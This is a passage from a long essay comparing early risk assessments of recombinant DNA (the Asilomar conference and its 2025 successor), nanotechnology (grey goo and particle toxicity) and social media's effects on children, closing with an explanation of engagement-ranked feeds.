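In July 1974 eleven scientists, including Berg, Boyer and Cohen, asked colleagues worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), described the first kind as experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second as experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. Because *E. coli* can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, the signatories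 feared that new genetic material might spread widely with unpredictable effects. They admitted acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also called for an international meeting on how to deal with the "potential biohazards", a phrase that already emphasised dangers from the organisms themselves over what people might do with them.

Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists everywhere observed the pause. Maxine Singer, a biochemist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), helped organise the meeting that followed.

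The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975 and had 155 participants: 83 from American research, government and industrial institutions, 51 from similar bodies abroad, and 21 from the press. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues explain in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* that they invited people chosen by the session chairs, people doing or considering the research, and experts on its hazards. Many participants therefore wanted the work to start again. Alex Capron, a law professor who attended, recalled in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that they were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be".

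### Matching precautions to the estimated hazard

The participants had almost no data on how likely an accident was, so unlike the reactor analysts, they did not try to calculate a rate. They ranked experiments by estimated risk and matched the precautions to the rank. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sets out four levels of precaution and a group of experiments to defer.

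| Estimated risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard accurately and expect it to be slight | Ordinary clinical laboratory practice, such as lab coats and no eating |
| Low | The organism is new, but the evidence suggests it will not be much more harmful | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
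| Moderate | The result might cause disease or disrupt an ecosystem | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, and weakened organisms |
| High | The disruption or disease could be severe | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, and rigorously tested weakened organisms |
| Too dangerous for the present | Work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes or with toxin genes, and some large-scale experiments | None considered adequate |

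The weakened organisms mattered most, because bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory would do little harm even if the gloves and cabinets failed to contain them. Participants planned such strains in unscheduled workshops, and the statement predicted that they would improve safety "by many orders of magnitude". It also described the risk levels as interim, called for regular reassessment, and listed basic unknowns, including how well laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory.

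Even this limited agreement was hard to reach. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the pause lifted with or without guidelines, and complained that nobody could measure the risks. In the final session the participants debated the draft section by section and voted by show of hands. An overwhelming majority supported resuming most research under containment. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for an institute that works on risks from AI, reports that Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against the organisers' document.

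### What the organisers left off the agenda

Biological weapons are the best-documented exclusion, because an organiser explained it in writing three months later. On 22 May 1975 David Baltimore, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on behalf of the American organisers. He said that the potential for new biological weapons was "inherent" in the technology, but that the meeting had not discussed it because the organisers were more concerned about what current research might do to public health (Baltimore, 1975).

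Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* adds that people at the time thought the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty banning such weapons, had largely resolved the problem. This is a weaker reason, because the treaty took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar, and has no provisions for verifying compliance, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. Baltimore was also unsure whether the treaty covered weapons made with recombinant DNA, and the purpose of the letter was to ask.

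Critics often complained that the Asilomar meeting ignored the ethical and legal implications of engineering plants, animals and people. Twenty years after the meeting, Berg and Singer replied that the organisers had left these issues out deliberately, partly because there was too little time and partly because it was "premature" to consider such speculative applications.

That answer might also cover commercial products, which were still years away, but it doesn't cover ownership of the technique. Cohen and Boyer applied for a patent in 1974 (Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*), the same year they both signed the letter calling for a pause. Berg learned of the patent a few weeks before Asilomar and was horrified, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025). Companies including Merck and General Electric sent scientists to the meeting, but the participants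 did not debate making money from recombinant DNA.

The organisers did include some concerns beyond the laboratory. One of their five subject areas was "ethical and legal concerns", and on the last evening several lawyers warned the scientists that they could be personally liable for an accident. Capron also told the participants that they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", because that was a decision for society. The summary statement includes a one-sentence warning of serious long-term problems from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture, but doesn't specify any. The meeting therefore considered commercial and agricultural harms, though it gave them very little weight, whereas it excluded weapons and human genetic change from its scope.

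People had raised both of the excluded risks, weapons and the alteration of human beings, before the Asilomar meeting. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, writes that earlier fears that someone would use gene splicing to make weapons eased in the early 1970s as the superpowers made progress on a ban. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, the debate on altering human beings began in the 1960s and reached a high point in the early 1970s. At a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about 80 people argued until midnight over the ethics of human engineering after Berg described the planned SV40 experiment. Berg would have preferred to talk about health hazards but, by one account that Cobb quotes, "couldn't get a word in edgewise".

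### Historians on the motives

Some historians doubt that lack of time is the whole explanation. Wright's *Molecular Politics* compares how the American and British governments responded as interest groups competed to control genetic engineering. In an email quoted in the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson's *Spineless. Again*, Wright calls Asilomar "an inherently political event". By this account, the meeting's purpose was to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls, so the organisers had to exclude the most fundamental questions about military, industrial and medical uses.

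There is some evidence for that motive. In 1974 Baltimore described the coming meeting as a way of "avoiding governmental responses", according to *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), an article by GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified food. Cobb thinks participants accepted safety rules because they feared harsher ones from the federal government. But the organisers could have wanted to avoid legislation and also been short of time, and neither remark shows why they dropped a particular subject.

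Cobb's point about the patent is more damaging. Cobb argues that if the public had known about it, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich quickly. The participants were judging how dangerous a technique was while two prominent researchers stood to gain from its use. Their financial interest doesn't make the safety rules wrong, and Cohen voted against them, but people relying on the scientists' judgement had good reason to want to know about it.

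The guest list may also have narrowed the discussion. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent, and Cobb thinks Meselson would have helped the participants understand that threat better. The historian Charles Weiner, whom GMWatch quotes, says Asilomar focused on "the means, not the ends", unlike the broader discussions scientists held from the postwar years to the early 1970s.

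### What became of the excluded subjects

The organisers of the Asilomar meeting regarded biological weapons as a problem for others to deal with. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb reports that members of the Soviet delegation at the meeting were involved in it.

Measured by deaths, the exclusion has done little harm so far. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but anthrax is a natural disease and recombinant DNA was not the cause. Imperiale and Casadevall know of no documented biological attack by one state on another in the 50 years since the treaty took effect. Grace reports that Baltimore later thought natural organisms still made more promising weapons than artificial ones. The assessment would be very different if it included what such a weapons programme could have done,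 though it's doubtful that a debate among biologists in California would have stopped a secret state project.

Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976, a year after the meeting, and its shares doubled in value when they began trading in October 1980. The industry now makes insulin, vaccines and many other medicines, so by leaving out commerce, the meeting missed benefits as much as harms. Berg and Singer were concerned that new ties between universities and companies might weaken the openness and trust that basic research needs. The Asilomar rules were also poorly suited to factories. According to OODA Loop's *Beneath the biotech boom*, the MIT scholar Robin Scheffler points out that the scientists had academic research in mind and that standards for industrial products came later.

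Modified crops caused a longer and more bitter dispute. In a 2025 statement reported by GMWatch, campaigners treated insect-killing and herbicide-tolerant crops as biotechnology disasters and complained that developers can avoid safety checks by declaring their products similar to conventional ones. Imperiale and Casadevall count pest-resistant crops among the technology's benefits. Berg and Singer thought the rules were too strict and partly blamed the debate that scientists had started. In their view, because that debate had focused on the novelty of the technique, agencies judged modified plants by special criteria and applied looser ones to conventionally bred plants with unknown genetic changes. If they are right, the narrow discussion of the 1970s left crops out and also influenced how regulators later treated them.

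Human genetic change took much longer. In November 2018, 43 years after the meeting, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. The organisers were right that nothing of the kind was imminent in 1975. It is also unclear whether an earlier discussion would have prevented the experiment. He Jiankui went ahead even though, as Berg and Singer reported, many scientists already thought by 1995 that nobody should even consider inheritable changes without clear medical benefit and complete assurance of safety.

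### How the original fear fared

The evidence on the danger the participants did discuss is unusually good, because the authorities relaxed the precautions in stages. The NIH issued its first official guidelines in June 1976. In February 1978 Berg drafted a new letter, never published, noting that more than 250 studies had found no sign of harm to people or the environment. The NIH loosened its rules by the end of that year, especially for *E. coli*, and in January 1980 put nearly all experiments at the lowest level of concern.

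Recombinant DNA research caused no epidemic. Berg and Singer wrote that, by 1995, scientists had carried out millions of experiments without incident and most of the work was unregulated. Some experiments were even done in schools. Researchers had also learned that genes move between species in nature, which weakened the argument that laboratory work was crossing a long-standing natural barrier. Imperiale and Casadevall conclude that the fears of "Frankenstein-type microbes" appear to have been "greatly overstated".

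*Social Control of Technological Risks* left open whether good management or luck explained the safe outcome. Millions of experiments, many under weaker rules, make luck an unlikely explanation. They suggest that ordinary gene splicing was never very dangerous and that the fear of it was largely a false alarm. Still, the alarm did some good. According to Grace, Berg later named better physical safety in laboratories as one of Asilomar's most important results. Many of those precautions would have been worth having anyway.

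This reassuring record is much weaker evidence about the safety of the experiments rated riskiest in 1975. Since late 2011 virologists have argued over "gain of function" research, in which scientists alter viruses to learn how dangerous natural ones might become. Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, believes some of the resulting viruses could start a pandemic, but concedes that virologists cannot prove it.

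These disputes are also about microbes escaping, but the newer experiments begin with microbes that already cause disease. In 1975 most of the worry was that a harmless gut bacterium might become dangerous by accident, and that fear proved wrong. The Asilomar participants recognised the difference and put work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes among the experiments to defer.

Some critics think that an accident of this kind has already happened. The statement reported by GMWatch calls a laboratory origin for COVID-19 "plausible", but Cobb says the claim that gain-of-function research caused the pandemic is mistaken. While that question is disputed, the pandemic can't count as proof that the fear of 1975 was sound.

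### The case for a narrow agenda, and the 2025 summit

Defenders of Asilomar argue that its narrow scope made agreement possible. The participants urgently had to decide whether to end the pause and on what terms, and they nearly failed to do even that. Biologists could hope to answer questions about containment, but they had no special knowledge of arms control, patent law or the ethics of altering children, and containment measures such as air locks would not have solved those problems. Cobb, though critical of the omissions, agrees that the meeting had "one limited aim, which could be attained by a vote".

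The field's small size also helped. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told NPR that so few people did this research in 1975 that gathering the experts in one room was completely appropriate. He doubts that it would work today, when the tools are cheap and widespread, and now thinks that researchers alone should not decide how science proceeds.

This is a good reason not to try to settle everything in four days, but a much weaker reason to say so little about what remained. The summary statement could have named weapons, human genetic change and patents as subjects that the meeting had not considered and that others should take up. Baltimore did this for weapons, though only in a letter to one agency. Bioethics centres, including the Hastings Center, founded in 1969, were already working on human genetics. The patent had no such forum, because the people who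 knew about it did not raise it.

In February 2025 a summit called The Spirit of Asilomar tried the opposite approach at the same site. About 300 people from six continents attended, roughly twice as many as in 1975, and they included social scientists, policymakers, activists, artists and a group of 60 younger researchers. The organisers chose five themes:

- research on pathogens, and biological weapons
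- artificial intelligence and biotechnology
- synthetic cells
- the release of engineered organisms outside the laboratory
- the future of biotechnology and the public's part in it

Weapons, once excluded, had become a main theme. The release of organisms had also become a practical matter, since farmers now use nitrogen-fixing bacteria on millions of acres. Someone asked whether the US Environmental Protection Agency had a framework for measuring the environmental risks of modified organisms, and was told it did not.

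The summit produced no single agreement. Over the following three months, participants drafted and endorsed 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only 10 per cent of attendees. In one, they condemned biological weapons. Participants also broadly agreed on limits for "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, which might evade immune defences. According to a report in *Science* that Wain-Hobson quotes, there was no consensus on artificial intelligence, synthetic cells, dangerous pathogens or engineered bacteria on farms. Two entreaties on using biotechnology in conservation only list the arguments on both sides.

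Some subjects were left out even though the agenda was not narrow. Cobb, who took part, reports no debate on human genetic engineering, gene drives (which spread a genetic change through a wild population) or gain-of-function research, although the organisers had highlighted the last of these. The absence of human genetic engineering may have mattered less, because it has had its own series of international summits.

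The wider guest list also drew objections. Before the summit ended, 49 organisations and 41 individuals had signed a statement, reported by GMWatch, rejecting it as "a closed-door event of screened participants". Several scientists critical of biotechnology had applied but were not admitted, although other critics attended.

Richard Roberts, a Nobel laureate who went to both meetings, told *Science* that the 1975 meeting had been "really good" and that the 2025 summit lacked "a really clear agenda". His comparison gives some support to the defence of narrow scope, but the meetings differed in more than breadth. In 1975 scientists had stopped their experiments and needed an agreement before they could resume them, while nobody at the 2025 summit needed its conclusions to resume work.

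## Nanotechnology: from self-replicating machines to particle toxicity

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at the scale of nanometres, or billionths of a metre. A human hair is roughly 80,000 nanometres thick. The best-known early fear was that tiny self-replicating machines might escape from a laboratory and multiply, much as biologists had feared a microbe might. Toxicologists were already studying whether very small particles might harm people who inhaled them. An official British review covered this inhalation risk in 2004, and no large harm that it missed has come to light since. Nanotechnology therefore counts against the view that experts usually overlook the harm that matters.

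### One word for two technologies

Hansen, Maynard and colleagues, in *Nanotechnology*, trace the word to Norio Taniguchi, who used it in 1974 for engineering materials precisely at the nanometre scale. The American engineer Eric Drexler gave it a far more ambitious meaning in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He proposed "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would place atoms one by one and could build almost anything, including copies of themselves.

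The US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 and defined the field as the control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres, where unusual properties appear. This definition includes ordinary materials made of very small particles, which contain no machinery. Examples are titanium dioxide in sunscreen, silver that kills bacteria in food containers, and carbon nanotubes, which are hollow carbon fibres.

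In its documents, the initiative promised invisible aircraft and smokeless industry but avoided association with Drexler's assemblers. According to Toumey's *Narratives for Nanotech* (2005), this protected the programme from accusations of spending taxes on fantasies. But both were still called nanotechnology, so a story about runaway machines could make people nervous about a face cream, and a scientist who dismissed the machines could seem to have addressed the dangers of the whole field.

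The ordinary materials reached shops quickly. An online inventory listed 212 consumer products said to contain them in March 2006 and 1,317 in March 2011. More than half of the later total were for health and fitness, a category that included cosmetics. The inventory gave no quantities. Published estimates of world nanotube production differed greatly. One was about 900 tonnes for 2003, and another was 65 tonnes of tubes and fibres for 2006.

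### The fear of runaway machines

Drexler imagined an assembler that copied itself every 1,000 seconds. If every copy did the same, the number would double 36 times in ten hours, to about 69 billion. The copies would outweigh the Earth in under two days, although he added that they would run out of raw material long before that. The main worry was a machine that could feed on living things. He wrote that tough artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days.

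This became known as the "grey goo" problem. *Engines of Creation* gave it only two paragraphs and a footnote, according to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, but popular outlets such as *Omni* magazine covered it the same year.

The fear reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines shared a danger that earlier weapons lacked, because they could copy themselves and get out of control. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years" and that a simple laboratory accident could then release grey goo.

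Joy's reason for expecting assemblers so soon was weak. Physicists had persuaded Joy that the technology might not work, at least not soon. Joy changed position in 1999 after hearing from a colleague that electronic circuits made from single molecules had become practical. But a molecule that conducts electricity is far simpler than a machine that can find its own raw materials and copy itself.

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, estimated how fast self-replicating machines could consume living matter. Rearranging chemical bonds gives off heat, so machines that spread quickly would warm their surroundings and be easier to detect. Machines slow enough to add only about 4°C to global temperatures would need around 20 months to finish. The estimate depends on how much energy the machines use, which nobody could measure, but 20 months would give people far more time to respond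 than Drexler's few days.

The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering ball-shaped carbon molecules, doubted that assemblers could work. He argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that their "fingers" would be too fat to fit into the space where atoms react and too sticky to let go of an atom. Drexler replied that enzymes and other parts of living cells assemble molecules without such fingers. Cells prove that molecular machinery can copy itself, but not that engineers could build an artificial kind tough enough to displace living cells.

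In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a paper on safer designs, announced in the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004). They argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports that they still thought the laws of physics allowed runaway replicators. The paper therefore removed a reason to build self-replicating machines, but it did not show that nobody ever would.

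Joy's 20-year period ended in 2020, and nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. Precautions don't explain why there has been no grey goo disaster, because there were no such machines to contain. In that sense grey goo has been a false alarm so far, though a less conclusive one than polywater, which scientists showed did not exist. The lack of a disaster is weak evidence about what such machines would do if someone built them.

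### The 2004 review

In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society, the country's national academy of science, and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. It wanted them to cover health, safety, the environment, ethics and society, and to consider whether the field needed new regulation. The sponsors of the American reactor studies and the organisers of Asilomar had each asked a much narrower question.

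The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) discussed self-replicating machines in an appendix, having found no evidence that anyone would build them in the foreseeable future. The reviewers worried more about free nanoparticles and nanotubes, which workers might inhale and companies might release into soil or water. They were much less concerned about particles fixed inside a solid product. The report called for immediate research and recommended that laboratories and factories treat manufactured nanoparticles as hazardous until the results arrived. It also recommended that regulators treat a familiar chemical as a new substance when a company made it as nanoparticles.

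The reviewers could draw on more than a decade of animal research. Hansen and colleagues describe experiments published in 1990 in which titanium dioxide and aluminium oxide particles 20 to 30 nanometres across inflamed rats' lungs much more than particles of 250 and 500 nanometres did. One explanation was that smaller particles have more surface area per gram. Spheres 25 nanometres across have ten times as much per gram as 250-nanometre spheres of the same material. A 1992 study found that surface area matched the damage better than mass did, although some later experiments found no such relationship. In 1995 another group reported more malignant lung tumours in rats that had inhaled nano-sized titanium dioxide for a long time.

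Particle toxicity therefore passes the foresight test for anything written in 2000. Joy's essay did not discuss it, but an essay by one computer scientist is hardly an expert assessment. The American programme's founders are more open to criticism. Klaessig (2021), in *Traversing Technology Trajectories*, calls their attention to health and the environment a "late awakening", because concern grew only in 2002 and 2003, as more companies became involved. The delay was two or three years, compared with decades in some of the earlier cases.

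Campaigners published concerns about nanomaterials before the academies did. *From Bio to Nano*, by Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues, quotes a 2003 demand by the campaign group ETC for an immediate halt to the commercial production of new nanomaterials. The British reviewers later addressed the same concern but did not go that far.

Earlier disputes may explain why officials listened so soon. In *Take a Little Risk?*, McCray and Eardley-Pryor describe how supporters and opponents of regulation drew analogies to nuclear power, asbestos, recombinant DNA and modified crops. The fight over modified crops was especially recent in Britain. If memories of these disputes prompted the review, assessors can learn from previous omissions, which is evidence that their blind spots are not permanent.

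### Nanotubes and asbestos in mice

Asbestos was the most alarming of these analogies. Its long, thin fibres can lodge in the lining around the lungs and cause mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears decades after exposure. Short fibres do much less damage. Some carbon nanotubes are also long and thin, and researchers had compared them to asbestos by 2001.

Poland, Duffin and Kinloch (2008), in *Carbon nanotubes introduced into the abdominal cavity of mice show asbestos-like pathogenicity*, tested whether length mattered for nanotubes too. They injected mice with one of four samples of multi-walled nanotubes (several tubes nested inside each other), two with long tubes and two with short ones. Other mice received long or short asbestos fibres. The nanotube dose was 50 micrograms, injected directly into the abdomen because its lining resembles that of the chest.

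After 24 hours or seven days, the researchers washed out the cavity and examined the fluid and tissue. Mice given long nanotubes or long asbestos had immune cells and proteins that indicated strong inflammation. They also developed granulomas, small scar-like clumps of immune cells. The short nanotubes caused no significant inflammation. The material that dissolved out of the tubes in water also caused none, which suggested that leftover metal from manufacturing was not the cause.

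The experiment used very few mice and lasted at most a week, so it could not show whether nanotubes cause cancer. Injection also bypassed the nose and airways, so the experiment did not show whether inhaled tubes would reach the lining. A 90-day study published in 2009 partly addressed this limitation by having animals inhale multi-walled nanotubes. Inflammation in their lungs became more common and more severe at higher concentrations.

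The result about length was worrying but also useful, because manufacturers can often choose shorter or more tangled nanotubes. It also meant that an assessment that gave one answer on the safety of all nanotubes would be wrong about some of them.

### What scientists and the public feared

*Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, 2007) reports surveys from the summer of 2007 that asked American nanotechnologists and members of the public the same questions about the field. By post, 363 highly cited scientists and engineers replied, a response rate of 39.5 per cent. Another 1,015 adults were interviewed by telephone, a response rate of 30.6 per cent.

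The public worried more than scientists about five of the seven drawbacks in the survey: loss of privacy, terrorism, an arms race, lost jobs and self-replicating robots. Scientists worried more about the other two, health and pollution. The figures below come from the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists* and, for the robots, the National Nanotechnology Initiative.

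| Possible harm | Scientists concerned | Public concerned |
|---|---|---|
| New health problems | More than 30% | 20% |
| More pollution | 20% | 15% |
| Self-replicating robots | About 5% | About 10% |

With samples of this size, the gap on pollution is barely larger than chance could easily produce, but the gap on health is less likely to be due to chance. Scheufele and colleagues thought the pattern unusual because experts on nuclear power and genetically modified food had mostly seen less risk than the public did. A smaller Swiss survey of 46 nanotechnology experts and 375 lay people had also found that the experts saw less risk.

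The American result is evidence against the simple view that specialists play down the hazards of their own work. Still, most of the scientists did not express concern even about health. The survey also asked only about seven drawbacks chosen by the researchers, so it could not reveal harms they had not listed.

The public's worries about privacy and jobs also needed answers that toxicologists could not give. Kearnes and colleagues criticise British policy on genetically modified crops on similar grounds. Regulators assessed whether each crop was safe, but people who objected to corporate control of food had no official way to raise this, so they argued about safety instead. Even a good programme of research on particle toxicity could repeat that mistake.

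### A check against twelve lessons

In July 2008 Hansen and three co-authors compared nanotechnology policy with twelve lessons that the European Environment Agency had drawn from earlier hazards, such as chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. One co-author, Andrew Maynard, was chief science adviser to a Washington institute that publicised the results. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Nanotechnology* (2008) reports their conclusion that the field was doing some things right but was "still in danger of repeating old, and potentially costly, mistakes".

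Critics objected that many of the government bodies promoting nanotechnology were also responsible for regulating it, the same conflict of interest that the Atomic Energy Commission had. They thought risk research lacked a strategy for producing clear answers, and that institutional barriers kept specialists in different fields from working together. They also wanted officials to involve the public more.

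These are faults in how governments handled a known danger. By 2008 the reviewers no longer complained that particle toxicity had been overlooked. Because they checked governments' conduct rather than harm, they could not show that the faults would injure anyone.

### Restrictions, reversals and injuries

American regulators had trouble with the initiative's definition of the field. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had 90 days to judge a new chemical and usually filled gaps in the evidence with data on similar ones. Klaessig explains that the promise of "unique" phenomena undermined this method, because a nanomaterial might have no similar chemical and its unknown properties might include toxicity. The EPA decided it had no legal authority to treat a known substance as new just because its particles were small. Silver and metal oxides therefore kept their existing status, while the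 agency treated each carbon nanotube as a separate chemical substance.

In 2017 an American appeals court struck down the EPA's conditional approval of a nanosilver product for plastics and textiles because the agency had not shown that the approval was in the public interest.

Expert bodies have disagreed about the safety of titanium dioxide, a food colouring in which only some of the particles are nano-sized. The European Union banned its use in food in 2022, after the EU's food safety agency could no longer rule out damage to DNA. In 2023 a joint committee of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency reviewed the evidence and saw no need for a limit on consumption.

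The European Union had also classified some titanium dioxide powders as suspected causes of cancer when inhaled. Its General Court annulled that classification in November 2022, and the highest EU court upheld the annulment in August 2025. The dispute centered on the 1995 rat study. The General Court found that the official scientific committee had misjudged how heavily the particles had loaded the rats' lungs. The annulment did not establish that the powders were safe.

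The evidence on nanotubes also still varies by type. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed one type of stiff multi-walled nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, but found too little evidence to classify other nanotubes.

Reports of human injury are few and hard to interpret. In 2006 about 100 people in Germany became ill after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, but tests found no nanoparticles in it. In 2009 doctors in China described seven women who developed severe lung disease after months of work with a coating that contained nanoparticles. Two of them died. The workroom was badly ventilated and the women had also breathed other chemicals, so the cause is uncertain. Studies of people who work with nanotubes have mostly been small. Some found signs of inflammation in blood or sputum, but they were much too short to detect cancer.

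### Why no large harm has appeared

The lack of any known disaster has at least three possible explanations, and different ones fit the fear of self-replicating machines and the fear of toxic particles. The simplest explanation for self-replicating machines is that the fear was misplaced, or at least very premature, because it relied on a wrong forecast of technical progress.

Early attention is a better explanation for particles, though the evidence is indirect. Factories and laboratories had advice to limit exposure before most consumer products reached the market, and the mouse experiment gave manufacturers a reason to avoid the longest fibres. To show that these precautions saved lives, researchers would need to compare careful workplaces with careless ones over many years. The Chinese cases come closest to such a comparison, but they are too few and too unclear to show whether the precautions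 saved lives.

Some of the fear about particles may also have been excessive. Many products hold their nanomaterials inside a solid, where few people can inhale them, and experiments often give rats and mice far higher doses than consumers encounter. These facts offer little reassurance for workers who handle loose powder every day.

It is also too early to rule out slow harm. If some nanotubes do cause cancer as asbestos does, and the cancer takes 30 to 40 years to develop, workers exposed in 2005 would fall ill mainly between 2035 and 2045. Manufacturers now put nanotubes in batteries and produce far more of them than in 2005, so more people could be at risk. The British reviewers warned about inhaled nanotubes in 2004, so a wave of such cancers would be a grave failure of regulation rather than a risk the reviewers left out.

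## Social media: early child-safety reviews and later harms

The reviewers who assessed social network sites in 2008 had far less evidence than the British reviewers of nanotechnology, who could draw on more than a decade of animal experiments, because Facebook had opened to the general public only in September 2006. Social network sites, unlike carbon nanotubes, also kept changing after they were assessed, as all the large companies rewrote the programs that decide what their users see.

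### Three groups of experts

Two reviews from 2008 come closest to an official assessment of what social network sites might do to children. In Britain, the prime minister asked Tanya Byron, a clinical psychologist, to examine the risks to children from the internet and video games. The Byron Review, *Safer Children in a Digital World* (2008), appeared in March. In the United States, the Internet Safety Technical Task Force reported to the state attorneys general in December. Its members included Facebook, MySpace and Google, and it relied on eight leading social network sites to describe their own safety work.

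The third group consists of three surveys of internet experts. The Pew Internet & American Life Project, a research organisation, and Elon University ran them between 2004 and 2008 to gather views on the coming decade or so. The surveys were not full assessments, because the experts were volunteers reacting to scenarios that the organisers had written. But they covered politics and adult life, which were outside the scope of both child-safety reviews.

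| Group | Main harms named | Nearest approach to later worries |
|---|---|---|
| Byron Review | Pornography, violent and hateful material, grooming, bullying, self-harm sites, misuse of personal data | Excessive use, mostly of video games |
| US task force | Sexual solicitation, bullying, problematic content | Depression, as something that put a child at risk online |
| Pew's experts | Surveillance, loss of privacy, attacks on the network, extremist groups | Addiction to virtual worlds, manipulation, polarisation |

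Byron used a grid devised by the research project EU Kids Online. The grid combined three kinds of encounter (content the child receives, contact from other people, and the child's own conduct) with four kinds of risk (commercial, aggressive, sexual and values-related). It included gambling, racist material and companies that harvest personal details, but had no entry for compulsive use.

Parents and children raised excessive gaming with Byron so strongly that she examined the research on "addiction" to video games, and her summary also mentions concern about excessive internet use. Her conclusions on internet risks, however, cover sexual material, strangers, bullying, harmful sites and commercial contact. So she gave compulsive internet use little weight, and the American task force's summary did not mention it.

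In their draft literature review, the American researchers Schrock and boyd treated depression mainly as a condition children already had when they went online. They reported that depressed young people were more likely to be harassed and also used the internet more heavily, which made it hard to tell where the risk lay. The five subjects they said badly needed research included sexual solicitation between minors and the use of mobile phones, but not whether the sites themselves might make some users depressed.

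Both reviews got much right. The task force called bullying and harassment the most frequent threats to minors, and the National Academies' *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024) cites a survey in which almost half of teenagers had experienced some form of cyberbullying. Schrock and boyd also corrected a widely repeated statistic that one in five or one in seven minors had received a sexual solicitation online. The figure included flirting, and 43 to 63 per cent of the solicitations came from other minors. Victims knew the sender to be over 25 in at most 9 per cent of cases.

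Pew's experts were more pessimistic about society than the child-safety reviewers were, though not on every question. In *The Future of the Internet*, Fox, Anderson and Rainie (2005) asked 1,286 respondents whether they agreed with a prediction that most people would use the internet to filter out opposing views and that politics would become more polarised. Of these, 32 per cent agreed, 37 per cent disagreed and 13 per cent challenged the prediction, but 48 per cent expected groups of political and religious zealots to grow.

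In the second survey, *The Future of the Internet II* (Anderson and Rainie, 2006), 56 per cent of 742 respondents agreed with a scenario in which virtual worlds would cause "serious addiction problems for many" by 2020. The scenario also predicted higher productivity, so it is unclear which prediction respondents agreed with. It described people losing themselves in artificial worlds and did not cover the habit of checking a phone many times a day.

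In the third survey, Elon University's *Experts and analysts assess the future of the internet* (2008), 56 per cent of 578 experts rejected the idea that the internet would have made people more tolerant by 2020. The writer Nicholas Carr predicted that businesses and governments would monitor and manipulate people on an unprecedented scale, and that "the line between marketing and manipulation will have largely disappeared".

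### How a feed ranks posts by predicted engagement

A social network user may have more than a thousand new posts waiting, and will look at perhaps fifty. The simplest solution is to show the newest first. Engagement ranking instead shows first the posts that the user is most likely to react to. A typical system works in four steps:

1. It gathers candidate posts from friends, groups, followed pages and, on many services, strangers.
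2. For each post, a statistical model trained on past behaviour predicts the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it or keep watching.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results.
4. It sorts the posts by this score, records what the user does next, and uses that record to improve the model.

In this invented example, a company gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 15 and a share 30.

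| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photograph | 20% | 2% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Results of a local election | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.35 |
| A false rumour that a minority attacked a child | 3% | 4% | 3% | 1.53 |

The rumour ranks first by a wide margin even though it is the post the user is least likely to "like". This happens because of the weights and because angry people comment and share, even if nobody at the company wants it.

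The weights that Facebook used to rank posts had similar effects. Documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, made public in 2021 showed that from 2017 the company counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. It later cut the weight of the angry face to zero. In 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that provoked comments and shares between users, and its staff warned that publishers and political parties were putting more outrage into their posts to suit the new formula.

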